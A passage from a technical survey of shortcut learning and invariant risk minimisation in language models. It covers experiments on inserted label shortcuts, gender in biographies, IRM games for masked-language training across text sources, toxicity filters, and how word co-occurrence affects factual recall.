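A *label-generated* shortcut is a property $Z$ that the label $Y$ causes, written $Y\to Z$. If a website put a badge on every positive review, the badge would be a label-generated shortcut. *Confounding* means that an unobserved common cause $U$ influences both the label and the property, $Y\leftarrow U\to Z$. A film's fame can be such a cause if it improves the reviews and also makes writers more likely to mention the title. *Selection bias* arises during data collection when the label and the property both affect whether an example enters the dataset, $Y\to S\leftarrow Z$, where $S$ denotes selection. If editors kept mostly long positive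 reviews and short negative ones, length would predict the verdict in their collection even if it did not among all reviews.

The study used three collections of English text, each with roughly 90,000 to 130,000 items. For Amazon book reviews, the task was to predict whether readers found the review helpful. News articles had to be sorted into four topics, and descriptions of film plots into thrillers and romances. Grunenwald and colleagues created two training environments for each combination of origin and collection, nine combinations in all:

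- **Label-generated.** They inserted a word that stood for a class, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". The word matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment, 90% in the other and none in the reversed test. They also gave 20% of the training texts wrong labels, so that the content would not be too reliable a guide.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable overrode some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word differed from the hidden variable in 1% of texts in one environment, 10% in the other and all of them in the test.
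- **Selection bias.** They inserted nothing and only chose which texts to keep. Among the film descriptions, for instance, 70% or 90% were long romances and short thrillers, while the test contained only short romances and long thrillers. They used length for the news articles too, and star ratings for the book reviews.

DistilBERT, a pretrained language model whose weights were kept fixed (*frozen*), turned each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRM trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, so the two methods could differ only in how they weighted the same features. IRM used the IRMv1 penalty.

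The "validation" columns below give accuracy on held-out texts that still contained the training-time shortcut:

| Origin | Texts | ERM, validation | IRM, validation | ERM, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Books | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | Films | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Common cause | Books | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
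| Common cause | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Common cause | Films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Books | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Films | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM did 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points better on the reversed test across all nine settings, but 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on the validation texts. The gains differed as much between collections as between origins. This makes sense because IRM's penalty depends only on how features and labels are associated in each environment, regardless of what produced the association.

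The gain was smallest for films with a common cause, probably because the shortcut was weaker. In the study's settings, the hidden variable matches 95% of the training labels for books but only 87.5% for films, while the original, correct label matches 80% for books and 87.5% for films. The content of a film description therefore predicted the training label about as well as the hidden variable did, so ERM was less likely to rely on the inserted word.

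The origin does matter if the environments change something other than the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues changed only how closely the inserted word followed the common cause. If the common cause's influence on the label had also varied, even a model that knew the common cause could not have found a stable rule for predicting the label. Changing how often each value of the common cause occurs leaves every causal link intact, but can still change what a visible sign of the common cause implies about the label.

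IRM probably still used the shortcuts to some extent, since it did worse on the reversed test than on the validation texts in eight of the nine settings. It is hard to tell how much it used them, because the study has no model trained without the shortcut for comparison, as the coloured-digit experiment did with its grey-image model.

### Label noise and the gap between environments

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the share of wrong training labels. For books with a label-generated shortcut, raising that share from zero to 25% reduced ERM's accuracy on the reversed test from 41% to 6%, while IRM's accuracy stayed at 67–68%. For news with the same kind of shortcut, ERM did better than IRM when all the labels were correct (81% against 73%) and much worse when a quarter were wrong (31% against 81%). This agrees with Qiao and Low's account of label noise.

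When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM behaved like ERM. IRM often started to discard the shortcut when its strength differed only slightly between them, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew, as Choe and colleagues had found with coloured digits.

Two details weaken these results. Grunenwald and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on reversed data in most of the settings they tried. They also state that IRM beat ERM at every penalty weight they tested, but their detailed results for the common-cause settings show ERM ahead in every comparison. Those detailed results also conflict with the gains in the table above, and the paper does not explain why. The evidence for label-generated shortcuts and selection bias is more consistent.

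### Gender in biographies

The inserted words have no natural connection with the texts around them. For a more realistic shortcut, Grunenwald and colleagues used *Bias in Bios*, about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a gender. They paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier did not receive the gender labels but could infer gender from names and pronouns.

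One experiment used biographies sampled so that the person had the usual gender for their profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. A quarter of the training labels were also flipped. In the test set, everyone had the less usual gender for their profession. Mean test accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM.

The label flips help to explain when ERM relied on gender. After the flips, gender matched about 70% of the training labels and the true profession matched 75%. Since the flips were unrelated to gender, gender would not improve the predictions of a classifier that always recognised the profession. It could help ERM only where the 768 numbers in DistilBERT's representation left the profession unclear. For the five pairs of professions that were most alike in this representation, ERM averaged 28.3% and IRM 72.3%.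 For five of the least similar pairs, ERM averaged 58.4% and IRM 85.3%.

The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where ERM scored 8.4% and IRM 47.1%. IRM removed most of the reliance on gender but still scored slightly below chance, because this could not supply the missing information about the profession. For disc jockeys and paralegals, IRM's advantage was only 6.6 points and varied by about 13 points between runs, so it may not be real.

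### Actors' names in film reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues ran an experiment much like the film-review example with its two websites. They replaced actors' names in 5% of a set of real reviews. In one environment, they always put Morgan Freeman's name into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. In the other, they did so for 85% of the replacements. Both names were already in DistilBERT's pretraining data, so the model may already have learned associations with them.

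They tested each review in its original form, with the name that agreed with its verdict and with the name that contradicted it:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the verdict | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the verdict | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The strong IRM penalty made accuracy depend much less on the name, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 4.3 points. Averaged over positive and negative reviews, a contradictory name reduced accuracy by 18.6 points with ERM and 4.9 with the strong penalty. Accuracy over all the test reviews fell from 73.9% with ERM to 70.4% with the strong penalty. A penalty weight of 10 raised it slightly above ERM's, to 74.5%, but a contradictory name still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points.

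The figure of 4.9 understates how much IRM depended on the names, because it averages two effects that partly cancel. With the strongest penalty, putting Freeman's name into negative reviews reduced accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler's name into positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The penalty had made the classifier treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good review instead of ignoring it. Ignoring their signs, the average effect is about 10 points. At a penalty weight of 75, the effects were a loss of 12.4 points and a gain of 0.1, a smaller average of about 6 points, and overall accuracy was higher, at 72.6%.

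When a quarter of the reviews contained a replaced name, ERM relied more on the names and IRM was more useful. With a penalty weight of 50, IRM reduced the average loss caused by a contradictory name from 29.1 to 11.5 points, and overall accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.8%. Dranker and colleagues had also found that IRM works better when more examples contain the biased feature.

### Why the gains were larger than before

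Dranker and colleagues used markers that matched the label at rates of 70% and 90%, and Grunenwald and colleagues inserted label-generated words that matched it at the same rates. IRM improved on ERM by about 4 points with the markers and by 38 to 58 points with the inserted words. Much of the difference is due to ERM's accuracy on reversed examples, which was 79% with the markers but only 12% to 42% with the inserted words. Grunenwald and colleagues had flipped a fifth of the training labels, repeated the inserted word throughout each text and used a frozen encoder, which could not adapt its features to the task.

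The frozen encoder also helped IRM. A linear classifier with 768 inputs can't fit about 70,000 or more noisy labels exactly, so it could not bring the penalty to zero by memorising them, as larger networks can. The two environments also differed mainly in one shortcut, which is close to the case where Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory requires only two environments. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when training changes the whole language model. Dranker and colleagues trained the whole model and found smaller gains, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the frozen encoder alone.

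The experiments are also limited because Grunenwald and colleagues always knew the shortcut and built the environments to expose it. In real text, a shortcut may consist of many small differences in style or vocabulary. The shortcuts they tested were also irrelevant to the label in Joshi and colleagues' sense, or nearly so. A person's gender doesn't determine their profession, and inserting "moon" doesn't make a review more helpful. The experiments therefore don't show how IRM would treat a negation, which a classifier must use in combination with other words.

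### Finding shortcuts nobody has named

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts without a known shortcut or any environments. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis or a high share of repeated words. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then runs the programs on labelled data and keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

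A pattern's association with a label in the data does not prove that a trained classifier relies on the pattern. UNMASK therefore uses a language model to remove the pattern from examples while preserving the meaning relevant to the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops, UNMASK treats the pattern as exploited. This also works for words that are necessary to the meaning, such as "not", because rewording a sentence to avoid the word should preserve the correct answer, whereas deleting it would change the answer.

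On MNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns, including the known ones for word overlap and negation. A BERT classifier relied on nine of them and a RoBERTa classifier on six. The odds of a particular label were ten times higher when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", but neither classifier measurably relied on this combination.

On film reviews, UNMASK found words that predicted the verdict, but none that the classifier exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct, because words of praise are part of what the task measures. The classifier may still have used such words, because an edit that removes one positive word but keeps the review positive will usually leave or add others.

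The same programs can sort the training data into groups for rebalancing. Giving more weight to examples where the patterns mislead raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65%. In a test of detecting toxic online comments, accuracy was measured on the combination of label and mentioned demographic group that the model predicted worst. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised this accuracy from 59% to 72%, compared with 70% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups.

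In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 kept their correct label. UNMASK often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured effect can overstate each pattern's importance. It also misses any shortcut that a short program can't detect, such as a difference in topic or style.

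## A language model trained across sources of text

Text usually comes with a record of its source. Peyrard and colleagues used these sources as environments for Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), so in principle researchers do not need to name a shortcut in advance. They also changed how the language model itself learns, whereas the experiments on reviews and biographies trained classifiers for particular tasks.

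They started from small versions of two pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and continued training them to predict masked words from the words on both sides. IRM's representation corresponds to the *body* of the network, which turns the context into vectors. Its classifier corresponds to the smaller *output head*, which turns those vectors into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

### Invariance as an equilibrium

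The training method comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020). It has no gradient penalty. Each of the n environments has its own classifier $w^e$, and the model predicts with their average:

$$w^{\text{av}}=\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^{n}w^e$$

Ahuja and colleagues treat this as a game in which each environment is a player. Each player chooses its own classifier to give the averaged classifier a low loss on that player's data. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can lower its loss by changing only its own classifier.

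At an equilibrium, the averaged classifier is optimal in every training environment, which is exactly IRM's constraint. To see why, suppose that some other classifier w′ had a lower loss in environment e. That environment could then replace its own classifier with

$$n\,w'-\sum_{q\neq e}w^q$$

which makes the average equal to w′, so the original choices were not an equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is already optimal everywhere, no player can gain by moving. The proof requires that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted, as they are for linear classifiers.

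This guarantee covers only the training environments and does not ensure that an equilibrium exists for a given representation. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) shows that with two environments and fixed features, no equilibrium exists if the best coefficients differ between them.

In the film-review example, let +1 stand for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let the actor's name be the only feature. The best coefficient is 0.8 on site A and 0.4 on site B. Each site has its own number, and the model's coefficient is the sum of the two (using the sum instead of the average makes no real difference). Both numbers start at zero, and each is set in turn to make the sum best for its site. Site A's number becomes 0.8, site B's becomes −0.4, site A's becomes 1.2 and site B's becomes −0.8. The sum alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 for ever, while the two numbers grow in size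 without limit.

Capping the numbers at ±2 ends the cycle. Site A's number stays at 2, site B's settles at −1.6, and their sum, the weight on the actor, stays at 0.4, compared with 0.6 under ERM. More generally, if the unstable features are uncorrelated with all the others, the capped game gives each one the smaller of its two coefficients, or zero if their signs differ. The weight on the actor would therefore be zero if site C, where the coefficient is −0.8, replaced site B in training.

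A representation that leaves out the actor would also solve the problem, but Ahuja and colleagues knew of no procedure guaranteed to find an equilibrium in such games. When they trained on coloured pictures of clothing, accuracy swung between about 88% and 75% as the model relied more and then less on colour. They chose a threshold by looking at the accuracy curve and used it to stop training in a low-accuracy phase.

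On the reversed test of the coloured digits, the game scored 49.1% with a trainable representation and 59.9% when the classifiers worked directly on the pixels. IRMv1 scored 62.8% and ERM 10.5%. On the clothing, the trainable version scored 70.2%, against 55.3% for IRMv1. Batch size also matters. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found the game about as accurate as IRMv1 on the digits when both used small batches (67.7% and 68.3%, averaged over several test environments).

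### Joint predictions and separate updates

Peyrard and colleagues adapted the version with a trainable representation. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each of the n sources its own copy of the pretrained output head.
2. Take a batch of text from source i and mask some of its words.
3. Pass the batch through the shared body, average the scores from all n heads, and turn the averages into probabilities.
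4. Compute the ordinary loss on the masked words.
5. Use the gradient of this loss to update the body and head i, leaving the other heads as they are.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the next source.

For a context x, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^{n}w_e(\phi(x))\Big)$$

where φ is the body and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. No head ever predicts alone. The loss function stays the same, there is no penalty weight to choose, and the extra computation is negligible.

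Ahuja and colleagues updated the body only occasionally, but Peyrard and colleagues found training more stable when they updated it each time they updated a head. Each body update reduces the loss on the current source, as in ERM, so any pressure towards invariance must come from how the heads change.

### Two sentences about a doctor

Peyrard and colleagues illustrate the aim with two sentences. In "MASK is the best doctor", nothing indicates the doctor's gender, but existing models give "he" a much higher score than "she". In "MASK is the best doctor, she is great!", the later "she" shows that the masked word should also be "she".

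Suppose "doctor" appears mostly with "he" in one source, but equally often with "he" and "she" in another. The link between "doctor" and "he" varies between sources, so an invariant model should not rely on it. Two pronouns that refer to the same person agree in both sources, so the model should still use that agreement.

If all the sources paired "doctor" with "he" equally often, the method would have no reason to remove the association.

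### Web pages, swapped genders and unseen domains

The first of three experiments used 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles as one source and 60,000 articles as raw web pages, including their HTML code, as the other. Peyrard and colleagues tested the model on predicting masked words in 25,000 clean sentences and measured its *perplexity*, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

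In the second experiment, the two sources differed in their gender associations. One was ordinary Wikipedia text. In the other, the researchers used a dictionary to swap gendered terms, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". Ordinary training on the pooled text is an established way to reduce gender bias when the two sources are the same size. The researchers tested whether the invariant method would also reduce this bias when the swapped source was smaller.

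To measure bias, they masked gendered terms in test sentences and compared the scores $s_f$ and $s_m$ that the model gave to the female and male terms:

$$B=1-H_2\!\left(\frac{s_f}{s_f+s_m}\right)$$

$H_2$ is the binary entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one term gets the whole score. A bias of 0 therefore means no preference.

The third experiment used the Pile, a large collection of text from 20 domains. The models trained on 11 domains, including patents, legal opinions and video subtitles. Peyrard and colleagues then tested them on unseen domains, including computer code, emails and medical abstracts, and on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. The paper's main text gives the number of unseen domains as nine, but its appendix lists only seven.

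They compared the invariant method with ERM and with two variants that isolate parts of it. One gives each source a head that predicts alone. The other averages the heads' predictions but updates all of them on every batch. The results for DistilBERT were:

| Training | Clean articles, perplexity | Gender bias, swapped source a quarter the size | Familiar domains, perplexity | Unseen domains, perplexity | GLUE score |
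|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one head | 4.71 | 0.372 | 26.02 | 31.52 | 72.12 |
| Separate heads | 4.65 | 0.363 | 22.73 | 31.16 | 72.22 |
| Joint heads, all updated | 4.66 | 0.322 | 22.31 | 32.80 | 72.34 |
| Joint heads, updated in turn | 4.43 | 0.309 | 20.25 | 30.32 | 72.45 |

The invariant method, in the last row, did best in every column, but some of its advantages were small. On clean articles, ERM reduced DistilBERT's perplexity from 14.43 to 4.71, so about 97% of the total improvement came from ordinary training on suitable text.

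In the gender experiment, the invariant method matched the bias of ERM on balanced data (0.308) with a swapped source only a quarter the size of the original. With RoBERTa the gap was larger, at 0.290 for the invariant method and 0.259 for ERM. These reductions in bias are modest. A bias of 0.372 means that one of the two terms gets about 84% of their combined score, and a bias of 0.309 means that it gets about 81%. The averages include runs of only ten training steps, so longer training may reduce the bias further.

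Part of the effect may come from balanced sampling rather than invariance. Training alternates between the sources, so each contributes the same number of batches even if one is much smaller, and this by itself balances the original and swapped terms. The variant that updates all its heads is also trained by alternating between sources, and with RoBERTa its bias was practically the same as the invariant method's (0.291 and 0.290).

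The swapping also affects associations that are not stereotypes. The basic pairs in the dictionary do not include first names, so "Mary" goes with "she" in one source and "he" in the other. An invariant model should therefore stop using names to predict pronouns, although many readers would consider it reasonable to infer a pronoun from a name.

In the third experiment, the invariant method lowered perplexity by 22% on familiar domains but only 4% on unseen ones. This is surprising because a method that discards source-specific signals should help mainly on unseen sources. The larger gain on familiar domains suggests that the extra heads or the equal turns helped in some other way. The updating schedule still seems to matter for unseen domains. Updating all the heads together gave a perplexity of 32.80, worse than ERM, while updating them in turn gave 30.32.

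Peyrard and colleagues also combined 1,320 results for each method, comparing runs with matching settings. They estimated a 74% probability that the invariant method beats ERM in such a comparison, a 97% probability that it beats separate heads, and a 63% probability that it beats joint heads that are all updated. Joint heads that are all updated had a 72% probability of beating ERM, so joint prediction accounts for much of the benefit and the update schedule adds less.

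### What a division into sources can achieve

The gain on GLUE was only a third of a point. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the Pile's domains may be a poor way to divide the text for those tasks, and say that different tasks will probably need different divisions. They warn against creating as many environments as possible, because the choice should reflect assumptions about how the text was produced. Their experiments do not provide a way to choose a division.

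Another difficulty is that a text often reveals its source, which can let a model satisfy IRM's condition without discarding anything. Peyrard and colleagues tested an extreme case, using English and Farsi Wikipedia articles as the two sources. Perplexity fell from 14.56 to 6.44, which shows that the method did not destroy what the model knew about either language. They suspect the model's body learned to recognise which language a text was in and process the two languages separately. A model could do the same with HTML code, legal opinions or emails. The sentence about the best doctor is different because it could come from either the original or the swapped source.

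The heads also stayed specialised. In one test, Peyrard and colleagues split a collection of emails and a collection of medical abstracts in half and trained with four heads. The heads moved apart during training, but heads for the same collection ended up much closer together than heads for different collections. This is compatible with an equilibrium, which constrains only the heads' average. However, none of the experiments directly tests whether that average is the best classifier for every source.

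### Tests on larger models

Peyrard and colleagues warn that large language models may behave differently from the small ones they used. No one appears to have published a test of their method on a large next-token model, though researchers have applied other forms of IRM to models with about seven billion parameters.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) ran the closest test in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They used a large model to rewrite reasoning problems so that the same logic appeared in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and treated the four fields as environments. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on worked solutions. Average accuracy on out-of-distribution problems was 63.8% with ERM and 66.7% with IRM. IRM took 3.8 hours per pass through the data, compared with 2.3 for ERM, and its penalty was sensitive to the learning rate.

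Their method, which suppresses the parts of each update that conflict across fields, reached 77.0%. Most of its gain over the ERM baseline came from the data. On three of the four benchmarks, the baseline scored 65.5%, averaging the updates from all four versions of each problem scored 74.6%, and the full method scored 78.8%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, used the IRMv1 penalty to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task would not restore it. Treating a fine-tuning task as an environment improved robustness by an average of 23% over an existing method across six tasks. But they focused on a single fine-tuning dataset, so the penalty did not compare environments and could not separate stable features from unstable ones.

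Other work uses the framework more loosely. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) interprets its results in terms of IRM, with different kinds of reasoning error as the environments. Lopez-Paz proposes using the contexts in which someone asks a question as the environments.

### Filtering generated text

Environments also matter when a separate classifier checks a language model's output. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that discards toxic text. The filter is trained on human comments but applied to generated text, whose distribution changes with every prompt. On an internet forum, for example, toxic posts may contain more grammatical errors than other posts. A filter that relies on those errors would let through grammatical toxic text from a language model.

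In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3 add errors to toxic comments in the training data and to harmless comments in the test data, so a shortcut that linked errors to toxicity would mislead a model at test time. ERM classified only 6% of the test comments correctly. V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences in loss between environments, reached 16% at best. The researchers had used their knowledge of the shortcut to define these environments, separating comments with many errors from comments with few.

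When the shortcuts are unknown, they propose corrupting the training data to remove the genuine signal, for example by scrambling the word order or by keeping only a comment's metadata, such as its date. A classifier trained on the corrupted data can use only what remains, which they assume to be spurious. Comments for which it makes similar predictions then form an environment.

Zheng and colleagues trained toxicity filters on comments from a news platform and tested them on GPT-3 text labelled by human raters. When they chose the penalty weight using a held-out training environment, none of the three invariance methods they tried did significantly better than ERM on either of two prompt sets.

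When they chose it using samples of the generated text, V-REx with environments based on comment information improved significantly on ERM for one set of prompts, those for offensive statements by people in various professions, reducing the loss from 1.02 to 0.69. Most of this improvement was in the filter's confidence, since its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 and varied widely between runs.

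## Recalling facts from words that appear together

A language model that predicts "he" from "doctor" is relying on *co-occurrence*, the tendency of the two words to appear together. Co-occurrence also affects how models answer factual questions. For example, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" and "Toronto" often appear in the same texts. Next-token training encourages this because any word that helps predict the next one can lower the loss, whether or not it is relevant.

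### What a feature is worth in bits

With logarithms to base 2, the cross-entropy loss is in bits, and guessing a fair coin toss costs one bit. Let Y be the next token, X the features of the context that the model uses, p the true distribution and q the model's. Since $-\log_2 q=-\log_2 p+\log_2(p/q)$, the average loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid X)\big]=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb E_X\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big)\Big]$$

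The first part is the *conditional entropy* H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the next token that remains when X is known. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero when q equals p, so H(Y | X) is the lowest loss any model can reach with the features X.

If the model can also use a feature Z, the lowest reachable loss falls by the *conditional mutual information*:

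$$H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)=I(Y;Z\mid X)=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid X,Z)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right]\ge 0$$

The reduction is zero only if Z and the next token are independent given X. The formula has no term for relevance or for whether the relation would hold in another environment. All its probabilities describe the pooled training data.

In the film-review example, where the model finishes a review with "good" or "bad", the verdict has an entropy of one bit before the model reads anything. The wording matches the verdict 75% of the time, so using the wording leaves

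$$-0.75\log_2 0.75-0.25\log_2 0.25\approx 0.81\text{ bits}$$

Adding the actor's name, which matches 80% of the pooled verdicts, gives odds of 12 to 1 when the two agree and 4 to 3 in the actor's favour when they disagree. The table lists the four possible cases:

| Wording | Actor | Probability given to the true verdict | Loss in bits | Share of training reviews | Share of reviews on site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
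| Right | Right | 12/13 | 0.12 | 60% | 7.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 4/7 | 0.81 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 3/7 | 1.22 | 15% | 67.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/13 | 3.70 | 5% | 22.5% |
| **Average loss** | | | | **0.60** | **1.69** |

Weighting each loss by its share of the training reviews gives an average of 0.07 + 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.19 = 0.60 bits. Using the actor's name as well as the wording therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.21 bits, so training pushes the model to learn the name too.

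On site C, where the actor matches the verdict only 10% of the time, the same predictor has an average loss of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.83 + 0.83 = 1.69 bits. This is worse than guessing by coin toss, which has a loss of 1 bit, or using the wording alone, which still has a loss of 0.81 bits. About half of the predictor's loss comes from the 22.5% of reviews in which both features point to the wrong verdict and the model is confident in it.

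How much a feature helps a model predict depends on what the model already uses. If the wording always matched the verdict, the actor's name would add no information. Factual sentences are close to that case, because "The capital of Canada is" nearly determines the next word. A model that has learned the fact gains almost nothing from knowing which cities often appear with "Canada". The derivation therefore explains why a model relies on words that often appear together before it has learned a fact, or when it has too little capacity or too few examples to learn it. It does not imply that a model with the lowest possible loss would answer "Toronto".

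### Word statistics enter the weights first

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calculates which statistics a network learns at the start of training. The network is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, but with only attention layers. Its *output weights* turn its internal representation into scores for the next token. At the start of training, this representation is little more than the current token. The *attention weights* control how much the network draws on each earlier token, and the *value weights* control what it takes from them.

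All the weights start at or near zero, so the model initially gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. The first update raises the score of word j after word i if j follows i more often than an even spread over the vocabulary would predict. After s steps with a small learning rate η, the output and value weights are approximately

$$W_O\approx s\,\eta\,\bar B,\qquad W_V\approx\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$$

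The matrix $\bar B$ contains *bigram* statistics, which describe pairs of adjacent words:

$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\left[P(j\mid i)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\right]$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The matrix $\bar\Phi$ describes longer-range co-occurrence, meaning how often one word appears anywhere before another.

The model learns longer-range co-occurrence later because the gradient for the value weights passes through the output weights, which are still close to zero. At step k the output weights are about kη times the bigram matrix, so each step changes the value weights in proportion to kη², and adding up the steps gives the formula above. The gradient for the attention weights passes through both the output and value weights, so the attention weights grow only with the fourth power of η. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the factors for the output, value and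 attention weights are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. These factors multiply different matrices, so they indicate the order of learning rather than the exact size of each effect.

While the attention weights are this small, the model draws almost equally on all the earlier words, so its scores are close to a sum of separate contributions, one from each word. "Canada" raises the scores of words that often appear with it, and so does "capital". The word "not" can add its own contribution, but it cannot reverse the effect of another word.

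Im and colleagues checked the theory by training a three-layer model on simple children's stories, where "red" often comes directly before "ball" or "truck", and "fish" often appears in the same context as "pond" or "lake". At a small learning rate, the learned weights had a cosine similarity above 0.998 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. At a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger model with components that the theory leaves out, the relations between words matched the predictions closely early in training. The match weakened later in training, starting in the earlier layers.

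*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found a similar sequence in models trained on child-directed speech with tokens describing the surroundings. The researchers measured how much a token for an object in the scene helped the model predict the matching spoken word. At first, the benefit followed how often the two had appeared together, but later improvements did not.

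Models may begin by relying on an even simpler statistic, how often a name appears in the training text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but France appears three times as often in the training text. At each stage of training, they tested whether the frequency of each name, its position in the question or the true answer best explained the models' choices.

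Small models went through these three strategies in that order, at least when the training data contained a suitable number of worked comparisons. With too few, the models never learned to answer correctly and settled on choosing by position. The preference for frequently mentioned countries came from the data, since it became much weaker when the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often. Favouring familiar names made some sense as a start, because larger countries tend to appear more often.

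### Companion words in factual questions

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) tested whether these statistics still influence the answers of fully trained models. Kang and Choi took facts from LAMA, a dataset covering 41 relations such as "capital of" and "born in", and gave models sentences with the last word missing. Four of the models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on the Pile, so they could count words in those models' training data. They treated a subject and a possible answer as co-occurring if both appeared in the same document, however far apart.

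Always choosing the word that co-occurred most often with the subject gave the right answer about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J, the largest of the four models. This method had a somewhat easier task because it chose only among words that were correct answers for some subject of the same relation, which excluded most unsuitable kinds of word.

The models were less accurate when the correct answer rarely appeared with the subject. GPT-J, for example, gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. "Google" appeared with "Bell Labs" in 5,167 documents and "Nokia" in 1,744. (The example of Toronto and Canada is also theirs, but it is hypothetical.) In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer was a more frequent companion of the subject than the correct answer was. The table groups the errors by how often the correct answer appeared in documents that mentioned the subject, and gives averages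 for some of the groups:

| Subject's documents containing the correct answer | Subject's documents containing GPT-J's answer | Errors where GPT-J's answer was the more frequent companion |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All errors: 46% | 35% | 38% |

Part of the trend in the last column is automatic, because if the correct answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will appear with it more often. The second column is better evidence. Even when the correct answer was very rare, GPT-J output words that appeared in about a quarter of the documents that mention the subject. But some of those words may be common everywhere. And in 62% of the errors, GPT-J's answer did not appear with the subject more often than the correct answer did, so co-occurrence cannot fully explain the errors.

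Rare facts are also harder to learn because the training text states them less often. Fine-tuning the models on an explicit statement of each fact did not fully solve this problem. All but the smallest model memorised most of the facts in the fine-tuning set, but accuracy remained lower for those that were rare in the original training text.

Kang and Choi then removed up to half of the fine-tuning examples, starting with those whose subject and answer co-occurred most. This helped GPT-J memorise the rare facts that remained, though it recalled fewer of the common ones. It made little difference on facts outside the fine-tuning set, which is unsurprising because learning who owns one company doesn't reveal who owns another.

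### Training texts that teach words or facts

The form of a training text can determine whether a model learns a fact or only which words go together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital city that was famous for an animal. They fine-tuned pretrained models on these facts in two forms. The *Narrative* texts stated each fact directly, in ten phrasings such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

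In the *Referencing* texts, the answer never appeared in the sentence about the fact. A text might list three cities with the colours red, green and blue, followed by the statement that the capital of a certain country "is colored in green". To predict "green", the model has to recall which city is the capital and look up its colour earlier in the text. If it can only narrow the choice to the three colours, its loss on that word is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Recalling the fact removes this loss, but the country's name alone doesn't help, because all three cities appear with it.

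Zhang, Li and Wu used two ratios to test what the models had learned. For a country h, its capital t and another city t′, they are

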